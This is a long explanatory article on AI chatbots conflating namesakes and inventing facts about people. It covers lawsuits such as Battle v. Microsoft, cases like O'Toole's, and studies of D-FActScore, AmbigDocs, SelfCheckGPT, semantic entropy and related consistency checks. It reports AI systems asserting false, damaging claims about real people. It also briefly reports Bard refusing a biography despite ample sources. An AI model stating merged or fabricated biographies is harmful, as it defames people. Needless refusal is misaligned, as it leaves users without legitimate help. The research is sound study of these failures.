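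### When the page doesn't contain the answer

Even a page about the right person may not contain the answer. If the workshop's site describes Marwick's trade but not her birthplace, a careful model would say that the site doesn't give her birthplace. *When the Text Is Silent* tested whether three commercial models from 2026 answer only from a supplied text, using short invented passages about people who share the names of 995 public figures. The models were told to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

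Some passages contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by giving a celebrity's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model replaced the passage's details with those from its training. Some earlier systems, by contrast, could answer from memory instead of using a supplied text.

Other passages left the details out. The only facts in one were that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they could not determine the person's occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes answered from memory and classified this Sheryl Crow as an entertainer. It gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did so for the unrelated control names.

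Almost all of these additions (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem. A reader who sees a link in a chatbot's answer might assume that the page supports every sentence, even when part of the answer came from the model's memory.

The effect appeared only for names the model recognised, which suggests it would be rare for obscure people with unusual names. Two of the models wrongly claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the control names, but this didn't lead them to add an occupation, age or country. However, ordinary users don't usually tell a chatbot to stick to the text, and the instructions affected the results. When the prompt promised a bonus for specific answers, the rate for occupation rose from 17.0% to 29.3%.

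An obscure person who shares a celebrity's name is at greater risk, because the model may add the celebrity's details to a page about the obscure person. In the experiment, replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated these additions, as did adding a reminder that the person in the text might only share a name with a public figure.

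## Jeffery Battle and other namesakes: when the facts belong to someone else

A chatbot can also confuse two people when neither is a celebrity. In July 2023, Jeffery Battle, a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor from Maryland, sued Microsoft over the AI summary that its search engine, Bing, showed for his name. The summary mixed facts about him with facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the two men have nothing in common but their similar names.

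The law firm BCLP quotes the summary from the complaint. The summary introduced Battle as "The Aerospace Professor", then said, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". It gave the charges as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and said he had received two more years for refusing to testify before a grand jury. A notice said that AI had generated the summary from several online sources. According to the complaint, the summary also linked to the Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle.

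Search engines have always listed pages about different people with the same name, leaving readers to work out who is who. Bing made that decision for them when it linked the two men with the word "However." According to the Volokh Conspiracy post, no other site was known to have connected them. The post argues that this also matters legally, because Section 230, an American law, protects a website that passes on other people's statements, but Bing itself added the harmful connection.

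No court has tested that argument on Battle's summary. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote that Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003 and that its terms sent disputes to a private arbitrator. Microsoft said he last accepted those terms in October 2023, three months after he sued. In October 2024 the court ordered arbitration and put the case on hold, without deciding whether the summary was defamatory.

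### True sentences in a false biography

In a database, a key is a value that identifies exactly one record, such as a passport number. A name is a poor key because several people can share it and one person can appear under several versions of it. A search for only the exact spelling "Jeffery" would miss pages that misspell the right man's name, but a search that includes other spellings will also return pages about Jeffrey Leon Battle.

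The spelling and the middle name distinguished the two men on the original pages. But writers in English usually shorten a name to the surname after the first mention, and both men are named Battle, so the summary lost the details that could have warned a reader.

Suppose Edda Marwick shares her name with a marathon runner. A chatbot searches for "Edda Marwick", finds the tuner's website and a report about the runner, and writes this biography:

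| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edda Marwick is a piano tuner. | Workshop website | Yes |
| She opened her workshop in Hull in 2004. | Workshop website | Yes |
| She looks after the pianos of two local schools. | Workshop website | Yes |
| Marwick also runs marathons. | Athletics report | Yes |
| In 2018 she received a two-year ban for doping. | Athletics report | Yes |

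The biography is false, even though every sentence has a valid citation and both cited pages are accurate. One person has the workshop and another has the ban. The word "she" treats them as the same person, which neither page supports.

### Why fact-by-fact grading misses the error

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that FActScore doesn't catch this kind of mix-up, because it checks each atomic fact separately. In their example, a Llama 2 model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the 1936 birth of a swimmer with the 1970 death of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each date for one of the two men, so the biography scored 100%.

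They proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguation"), which works in three steps:

1. Put facts in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same individual.
2. Find the real person who best matches each group.
3. Check the facts in a group against that person's page only.

The score of a biography $y$ is then

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } y \text{ that are true of their group's person}}{\text{number of all facts in } y}$$

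A reader would assume that all five facts about Marwick describe one woman. The tuner is the best match, but only three of the five are true of her, so the score falls from 100% to 60%. If the chatbot had written "Another Edda Marwick runs marathons" and attributed the ban to that runner, both scores would be 100%.

Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge people who share a name. They built a dataset called AmbigBio from 500 names chosen at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and the model had to write a biography from them, with citations. Human graders then checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

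| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies seemed to describe one person but contained facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT's biographies mostly kept the namesakes apart and made clear that there were several. The two scores also rank Llama and Tulu differently. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, while Tulu was better at telling people apart.

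Making the model larger barely helped. Llama 2 70B reached 86.4% on an automatic version of the score across all 500 names, and the 13B model reached 86.0%. The larger model included more people in each biography but did not separate them properly. Showing the models worked examples with ambiguous names did not reliably improve the score either.

All these models date from 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest. The test was also easier than the open web in one respect, because the models could see Wikipedia titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", that already distinguish namesakes. Private people have no such titles. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student without a Wikipedia article. A checker would have to work out whether a LinkedIn profile and a list of publications belong to the same person, perhaps by looking for links between them.

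D-FActScore still understates some errors because it weights every fact equally. A biography with 19 true facts about Jeffery Battle and one conviction that belongs to a namesake would score 95%.

Sometimes a model wrote about only one person even though the search had found several. It chose the one with the most page views only 45% to 55% of the time, although Chiang and Lee had expected it to choose that person. Fame therefore doesn't reliably predict which namesake a chatbot will describe.

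### Five ways to answer an ambiguous question

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) studied the same problem with short questions about people, places and other things that share a name. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The models received up to five documents, each with a correct answer for a different namesake, so a failed search could not explain a bad answer.

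Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five types. The table gives the percentage of each type for two OpenAI models. The last column shows GPT-4's results after it was given two worked examples of a complete answer.

| Type of answer | What it would look like for Grundy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both men, each with his own dates | 7.0 | 38.9 | 58.6 |
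| Partial | Felix Grundy and his dates only | 47.4 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Ambiguous | One set of dates for "Senator Grundy" | 18.9 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Merged | Both sets of dates for "Senator Grundy" | 20.2 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| No answer | Declines | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

When asked the real question, Llama 2 7B merged two senators named Grundy into one who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The dates make this error easy to spot, but a piano tuner with a doping ban is harder to recognize as an error because such a person could exist.

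GPT-4 gave far more complete answers than GPT-3.5 but merged namesakes about as often. Without examples in the prompt, the five models tested merged namesakes in 19% to 23% of their answers. Adding the two examples cut GPT-4's share to 13%, so part of the problem was that the original prompt had not made clear what a good answer should contain. GPT-4 answered only 500 of the 7,220 test questions because of its cost, so its figures are less certain than those for the other models.

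Another test suggests that the errors arise when models combine documents rather than when they read them. Lee and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each correct answer appeared together with words identifying the namesake it belonged to. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 when given one document at a time, but between 0.23 and 0.47 when given all the documents together. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a model with one document could use the shared name without losing points, and some of the drop comes from answers that the models left out. Still, the models could usually find the fact when given only one namesake's document.

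### Namesakes inside GPT-5.1

A model can also merge people without searching, because its training text contains names without any permanent identifier for the people behind them. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, examined this by extracting 38.4 million statements from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and sorting them into separate entries for people, places, films, organisations and much else.

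Their system began with one entry and asked GPT-5.1 for facts about it. It then processed the names in those facts as follows:

1. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, compares a name with the five most similar entries already in the collection. It sees the fact that produced the name, so it can tell that an actor's "notable work" called *Munich* is a film and not a city.
2. If no entry fits, GPT-5.1 writes a short description of the new person or thing.
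3. GPT-5 mini compares this description with those of entries that have exactly the same name.
4. If there is still no match, the system creates a new entry. Later questions about it include the description, so that GPT-5.1 gives facts about the film rather than the city.

The finished collection has about 1.6 million entries, of which 131,990 share a name with at least one other entry. These entries have 41,275 distinct names, or about three entries per name. A version of the system that identified entries by name would have merged all the entries under each shared name. When Hu and colleagues ran such a version on ancient Babylon, it combined the city of Paris with the Trojan prince and treated several people called Zechariah as one.

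The descriptions made a large difference. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the system had attached a new mention to an existing entry of the same name, and 98 were correct. They also checked 100 pairs of entries with the same name, and all the pairs were distinct. The 98 correct cases probably include many easy ones, such as repeated mentions of a famous city. In a harder sample of 100 names that needed new entries, the system wrongly merged five into existing entries when the researchers left out the comparison of descriptions.

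The system made more mistakes with different versions of a name. When it decided that two different names meant the same person or thing, it was wrong in 9 of 100 cases. Battle's summary involved this kind of decision, since "Jeffery Battle" and "Jeffrey Leon Battle" are different names.

These results suggest that recent models can tell most namesakes apart if a system makes them identify which person is meant every time a name appears. They don't show how often a chatbot does this unprompted when a user gives only a name. The test with the plumber in Winnipeg who had a celebrity's name doesn't show this either, because each passage described only one person and the models never had to choose which of two pages to rely on. Adding "the piano tuner in Hull" to a question about Marwick gives a chatbot roughly the same kind of information that the descriptions gave GPT-5 mini.

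### A fiddler, a court reporter and a columnist

Products in everyday use still make these mistakes. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac said a First Nation had cancelled one of his concerts because Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had wrongly described him as a sex offender. He said the overview had confused him with another man with the same surname.

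Chatbots can also confuse people who don't share a name. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as guilty of crimes he had covered. His name appeared on the same pages as the crimes because he wrote the reports, and a system that links a name to whatever is near it can mistake the reporter for the defendant.

The Irish columnist Fintan O'Toole has had both experiences. O’Toole, in *I have had more wives than Henry VIII*, lists the spouses and children that AI Overviews and ChatGPT have given him. He has had one wife and has two sons. Some of the false wives have a traceable origin:

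| Supposed wife | Where the claim may have come from |
|---|---|
| Siân Phillips, actress | She was married to the actor Peter O'Toole |
| Eileen Flynn, teacher | O'Toole mentioned her in a column, close to the words "our wedding" |
| Dervla Murphy, travel writer | Wikipedia carried the false claim until the year before the column |
| Aoife Moore, journalist | No evident source |

Apart from the Wikipedia entry, the origins are O'Toole's own guesses, but they are plausible and show why one question can produce so many different answers. A chatbot that draws on Peter O'Toole's life will name Phillips, and one that misreads the column will name Flynn. The AI even said that Fintan and Peter O'Toole were not directly related but still gave Fintan Peter's wife and children, so stating that two people are different evidently doesn't stop a chatbot from mixing up their facts.

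### When there may be no other person

In a merged biography, the damaging fact is true of another person. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes a 2026 lawsuit, *Murray v. Alphabet*, in which a Utah man claims that Google's AI Overview falsely linked him to sex crimes and that the accusations appear nowhere else. If he is right, the AI made them up rather than taking them from the record of someone with the same name.

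Murray says in the complaint that strangers confronted him in shops, clients left and his cleaners stopped coming after their mother learned of the accusations. None of this has been proved. It is also hard to show that no source exists, because Murray is a common surname and a failed search doesn't rule out an obscure page about a namesake.

An error can also start from a real document about the right person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes claims by Sergii Grybniak, whom the American financial regulator had accused of fraud in a sale of crypto assets. A federal court found that he had failed to register the sale but did not rule that he had committed fraud. Grybniak alleges that AI systems from Google and X reported that a court had found fraud. The blog's reading of the documents supports him on this point.

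These differences affect how someone can trace an error. If the chatbot may have merged two people, searching for the damaging claim without the first name, or with other spellings, may bring up the other person. If it overstated a document, the cited page contains the correction. If it invented the claim entirely, neither method will find anything.

### What courts have assumed about readers

Courts have so far applied ordinary defamation law, with different results at different stages of a case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. OpenAI argued that Riehl knew the claim was false and that its terms told users to take care with ChatGPT's output (Ballard Spahr, 2024). In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. According to Mondaq, the court held that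 no reasonable reader would take the output as fact after such warnings, and that OpenAI had not been negligent. Riehl had never republished the claim, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual damage. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let a similar case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go ahead (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and cited made-up sources. He also alleges that he met two people who had seen the claims, one of whom expressed belief in them. Google pointed to its disclaimer, but the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage. She rejected Google's argument that he had not shown that anyone received the statements, and she made no finding on whether they were false.

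The Georgia court's view of readers fits Riehl, a journalist who was already researching the lawsuit he asked about. It fits a concert organiser or a worried parent less well, because they may have no reason to doubt what they read.

A warning to check the answer also helps less when a chatbot confuses namesakes than when it invents facts. If Starbuck's account is correct, anyone who looks for his alleged crimes in the cited sources should discover that the sources don't exist. The link in Battle's summary, however, led to a genuine Wikipedia page that confirmed the prison sentence. To find the mistake, a reader would have had to compare the full name, age or career of the man on the page with those of the man they were looking for.

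## SelfCheckGPT: asking the same model again

Daniel Russell, a computer scientist from Google, asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 for a 500-word biography of himself. About half of it was correct. He asked again, requesting accuracy and citations, and the result was no better. Many of the supposed facts had changed, and the cited works often didn't support the claims. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, declined because it had too little information about him, even though the first 26 results of a Google search for his name and profession were about him.

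Russell changed his prompt between the two attempts, so the new wording may explain some of the differences. But even someone who knows nothing about him could spot an error by comparing the results, because if two biographies give different years for the same event, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, a reader who saw all three birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai would know that at least two were wrong, but couldn't tell that from a single date.

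A self-consistency check means asking one model the same question several times and trusting only what it repeats. It needs no outside source, which makes it attractive for checking claims about someone like Edda Marwick, who may have a single web page or none. How well it works depends on how much more often a model contradicts itself when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Scoring each sentence of a biography

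*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an early and influential version of this check. The idea behind it is that a model should keep stating a fact it has learned, while invented details should differ from one attempt to the next. Manakul and colleagues tested this on biographies by GPT-3, in four steps:

1. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about a person at temperature 0, where it always takes the likeliest token.
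2. It wrote 20 more passages about the same person at temperature 1, where the facts can vary.
3. Software compared each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others.
4. The average of the 20 comparisons became the sentence's score. Higher scores meant less support.

In one variant, another language model reads one of the 20 passages and answers whether it supports the sentence. The score of sentence $i$ is then

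$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{i,n}$$

where $N$ is the number of extra passages, and $x_{i,n}$ is 0 if passage $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. Suppose the first passage gives York as Marwick's birthplace. If 8 of the 20 others agree and 12 name Leeds or Hull, the sentence scores 12/20, or 0.6.

The test covered 238 people and 1,908 sentences. Human annotators found that 27% of the sentences were accurate, 33% had minor errors and 40% had major ones. The table shows how well five ways of comparing passages matched these judgements. The first two columns measure how well the scores rank the sentences. A perfect ranking gets 100, and a random one gets the percentage of sentences that are of the kind being detected. The last column is the correlation between a biography's average score and the human verdict on it.

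| Way of comparing | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| Similarity between sentences | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Questions about the passage | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| A model trained to spot contradictions | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

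The check was much better at identifying false sentences than true ones, partly because there were nearly three times as many false ones. The best variant scored 67 at identifying true sentences, which means roughly that, averaged over the possible cutoffs, a third of the sentences it picked out as reliable contained an error.

Manakul and colleagues avoided very obscure people by choosing these 238 from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia texts in their source dataset. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone like Marwick, and there is a statistical reason to expect worse. As an invented example, suppose a check passes 80% of true sentences and 10% of false ones. If 27% of the sentences are true, about a quarter of those that pass will be false. If only 5% are true, about 70% of those that pass will be false, even though the check's pass rates haven't changed.

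The rates could also be higher or lower for more obscure people. A model that has learned nothing about Marwick might invent a new career for her each time, which the check would catch easily. Or it might repeat the same bland guesses, which would pass the check.

Namesakes cause a different problem. If one attempt describes the piano tuner and the next describes the marathon runner, the check counts the two descriptions as contradictory even when both are accurate.

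### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Comparing whole passages is clumsy when the question has a short answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, proposed a measure that works on groups of answers. The model answers a question several times, and software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in 1961" and "1961" therefore count as the same answer to a question about Marwick's birth year. In the simpler version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers, semantic entropy is

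$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose ten attempts produce four different years:

| Year | Answers | Share $p_c$ | $-p_c \ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 1958 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1964 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1970 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The entropy is about 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different years would give 2.30, the highest value for ten answers. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if the year is wrong.

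The result also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, a model that gives York a slightly higher probability than any other birthplace for Marwick would answer York nearly every time. The entropy would then be close to 0, although the model would have no more information about Marwick than at temperature 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question several times, and the claim's score was the average entropy of the answers.

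This method separated true claims from false ones better overall than two alternatives, one of which simply asked the model whether the claim was true. One alternative did better, but only after each method had rejected the fifth of the claims it rated most suspect. The sample of twenty-one people is small, but they are closer to obscure than the subjects of the SelfCheckGPT test. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not mistakes that a model makes consistently.

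### Two answers and a decision on SimpleQA

Newer models still contradict themselves often enough for the check to be useful. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version in their February 2026 tests on SimpleQA, whose questions cover many subjects besides people. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't.

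A penalty of 1 lowers a model's score by the share of questions it gets wrong, so its error rate is the published score without the penalty minus the score with it. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, that is 0.71 − 0.43, or 28%. The last two columns below are calculated this way, and each error rate may be off by a percentage point because the published scores are rounded. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the check.

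| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 28 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 45 → 37 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors but only a third of Claude's. Without the check, Claude already declined about a third of the questions, while the others declined 1% to 7%. Claude may therefore have declined many of the questions on which it would have contradicted itself, though the experiment didn't test this.

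The models also lost between 3 and 13 correct answers per 100 questions. Some loss is inevitable, because a model that gets a question right 60% of the time will get it right twice in a row only 36% of the time.

Even after the check, between an eighth and more than a third of the remaining answers were wrong. When Kalai and colleagues instead told the models never to abstain and had them choose the better of their two answers, accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. Comparing two answers evidently helps a model decide when to abstain much more than it helps the model find the right answer.

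Marwick's birthplace shows how the check can fail. Suppose the model again gives York a 40% probability, Leeds 35% and Hull, the right answer, 25%. Two answers agree 34.5% of the time:

$$0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$$

The model now gives a wrong town in about 28% of conversations instead of 75%. But of the answers that pass, 46% are York, 36% are Leeds and 18% are Hull, so 82% are wrong, compared with 75% of unchecked answers. Someone who receives an answer is therefore more likely to be misled than before. This happens because requiring agreement favours the answer the model already gives most often, which here is wrong.

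### Why an invented answer can repeat

The York example has three fairly close candidates. If the model instead gave York a 90% probability, two attempts would both produce it 81% of the time, and ten attempts would all produce it 35% of the time. A model can give a wrong answer a probability this high even though it has learned nothing about the person.

The check also works better when a question has many plausible answers. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays will repeat itself only 0.3% of the time, so the check should catch nearly all of these guesses. But a model that guesses whether someone is married or single will repeat itself at least half the time.

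ChatGPT's guesses about people's families can vary little. A writer for Prospect, a British magazine, asked a group of friends, some of them notable academics, to request their own biographies from ChatGPT. Nearly every biography included a spouse and two children, even when the person was single. ChatGPT described one recently divorced friend as married with two children. When the writer questioned this, it replied that she had announced her divorce on her blog in 2019. These biographies were of different people, but a detail that ChatGPT gives to nearly everyone will presumably also recur when someone asks about the same person again.

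The model may also guess from the name, as ChatGPT may have done when it linked Arve Hjalmar Holmen to Trondheim. If "Edda Marwick" sounds English, the model may give the same large English town every time, even if that is wrong. This is a plausible cause of repeated errors, but it has not been demonstrated.

Later training can also strengthen a falsehood the model made up itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its final answer, whether or not its reasoning is true. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest, but its reasoning places the mountain in Arizona. The reward makes the whole text more likely in future, including the false location.

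To measure the effect, the researchers trained six open models and collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. They wrote a multiple-choice question for each, with the false statement as one option, and tracked how often the models chose it as training continued.

- Models chose falsehoods from rewarded reasoning 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.
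- It made almost no difference whether the model had corrected the false statement later in its reasoning.
- The effect was strongest for the questions that models found hardest.
- When "None of the above" was an option and was the right choice, models picked it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

The falsehoods mostly persisted through a second round of training. The test doesn't show that a chatbot would state them unprompted in conversation, because choosing an option is easier than producing one. But the models did assign higher probabilities to the false statements as text. The training questions came from a trivia collection and a set of articles and stories, which are unlikely to mention a private person. This cause is therefore more likely to affect minor public figures than Marwick.

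Web search can also make an error stable. If the chatbot finds the same two pages each time and merges the two namesakes, its answers will all agree. Jeffery Battle could have repeated his Bing search and seen the same conviction reported each time, because it came from a Wikipedia page that would still have been there.

### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model is wrong when it gives the same answer almost every time. It tested the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI released in 2025. For a course assignment, 53 people asked the models each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from two sets that don't test knowledge of people: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

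When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Across all the GPQA questions, it was wrong 52% of the time, so high agreement was only weak evidence that the answer was right. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the questions.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions but gave less consistent answers. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Greater knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the larger model was more consistent. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

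Agreement was still positively correlated with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, though the correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. They were generally stronger on AIME, where the model has to produce a number, than on GPQA, where it chooses among four options. A question about a birth year is more like those on AIME. Shuffling the options also showed that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain positions in the list, which can't happen with an open question about Marwick. Agreement may therefore be a better sign of correctness for questions about people than the 48% suggests, but this experiment can't show how much better.

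On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's answers correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31) than its stated confidence did (0.21). With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine why wrong answers agree. A fixed preference explains part of the agreement. If a model gives the same wrong option a 70% probability every time, about 35 of 50 answers will agree on it. The rest must come from something that makes the 50 answers in one run more alike than that, such as one person's particular prompt.

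For each question, the researchers estimated the model's preferences from other people's runs and simulated independent answers with those preferences. They then calculated

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated runs with a wrong majority}}{\text{average agreement in real runs with a wrong majority}}$$

A $\phi$ of 1 means that fixed preferences reproduce all the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 family, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it was close to 1 on both tests. The open models were sampled with a different procedure, which may explain the gap better than the models themselves do. Like Ding's audit, the analysis covers only science and mathematics.

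If a model's wrong answers about people agree for the same reason, asking more times won't remove the agreement. A model that gives York a 70% probability will name it about 7 times in 10 attempts and about 700 times in 1,000, so the larger sample only measures the preference more precisely. Rewording the question may be more useful, since the facts that models recalled in Staufer's test varied with the phrasing. On AIME, preferences that differ from run to run could also explain the agreement that fixed preferences didn't.

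### Checking the facts around an answer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose checking what a model knows about related facts as well as the fact itself. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model's consistency across the original attempts had not shown how easily misleading context could change its correct answers.

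Their score combines the target question with questions about related facts:

$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of attempts that answer the target question correctly, $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for related question $i$, and $m$ is the number of related questions. Suppose a model correctly states Marwick's trade in every attempt, where she trained in 80% of attempts, and when she opened her workshop in 20%. The score is $1 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}$, or 0.4, although a test of her trade alone would give 1.

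Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions, and looked at the facts that a model got right every time. Pressure from simulated peers lowered accuracy by 11% to 19%, depending on the model, for the third or so of these facts with the highest scores, and by 23% to 29% for the third with the lowest.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. It learned the answers to 100 questions it had previously failed to answer, and then got 60.6% of them right in the stress tests. A comparison method that trained on supporting background information reached 33.4%. They summarise the gain as a reduction of about 30% in brittleness.

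However, this work doesn't detect stable fabrications. The score counts correct answers, so someone has to know them already, and the stress tests covered only facts the model had right. Xu and colleagues also warn that the training could make a false belief harder to correct.

A reader can still borrow the idea of asking about related facts. If a chatbot says that Marwick was born in 1971 and opened her workshop in 1975, one of the dates must be wrong. But a made-up biography can be coherent, and this informal use of the method is untested.

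### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, try to build the check into the model. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model on worked examples with five parts:

1. an answer to the original question
2. a second question that tests this answer, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies
3. an answer to the second question
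4. a new answer to the original question
5. a judgement of whether the first and last answers are consistent, followed by the answer or an abstention

Some training examples contain false answers, because the model has to learn what inconsistency looks like. Training on those answers could teach it the falsehoods, a danger Atmakuru and Goyal describe. VeriFY therefore keeps known false answers in the examples as context but does not train the model to imitate them.

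The table shows the percentages of trivia questions from TriviaQA that three small models answered correctly and incorrectly. They abstained on the rest. "Repeated answers" is an ordinary self-consistency check without special training, and the VeriFY column uses the version that excludes everything up to the last false answer.

| Model | Original (right / wrong) | Repeated answers (right / wrong) | VeriFY (right / wrong) |
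|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |

For Gemma, VeriFY was only slightly better than repeated answers, though it doesn't require generating several complete replies. For Llama and Qwen, it kept many more correct answers but also gave more wrong ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm an error does. Someone checking whether a stranger has a criminal record may prefer Llama with repeated answers, which was wrong 2.1% of the time, even though it declined to answer far more often.

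The gains were smaller on questions from other collections. On HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts, 44.2% of the original Gemma 2 9B's answers were right. This rose to 54.3% with VeriFY and 55.9% with repeated answers, so nearly half the answers that passed either check were wrong.

VeriFY's training examples also leave out the hardest errors to catch, which are wrong answers that the model repeats. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was right and the later one agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the later one disagreed. They discarded repeated wrong answers because these would have taught the model contradictory lessons about what agreement means. A model trained this way learns to abstain when its answers about Marwick differ, but its training doesn't cover a false birthplace that it gives every time.

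## Several chatbots, several spouses: what a second model can show

Ben Fritz, the AI editor of the Wall Street Journal, found that chatbots couldn't tell him who he was married to. Various models wrongly named a tennis influencer, a woman from Iowa and a writer he had never met, according to Al-Sibai in *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*. Fritz didn't say which models they were.

Al-Sibai, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude similar questions, apparently in early 2025. Okemwa, in *AI gone wild*, describes another attempt, for the site Windows Central, that produced no false spouse.

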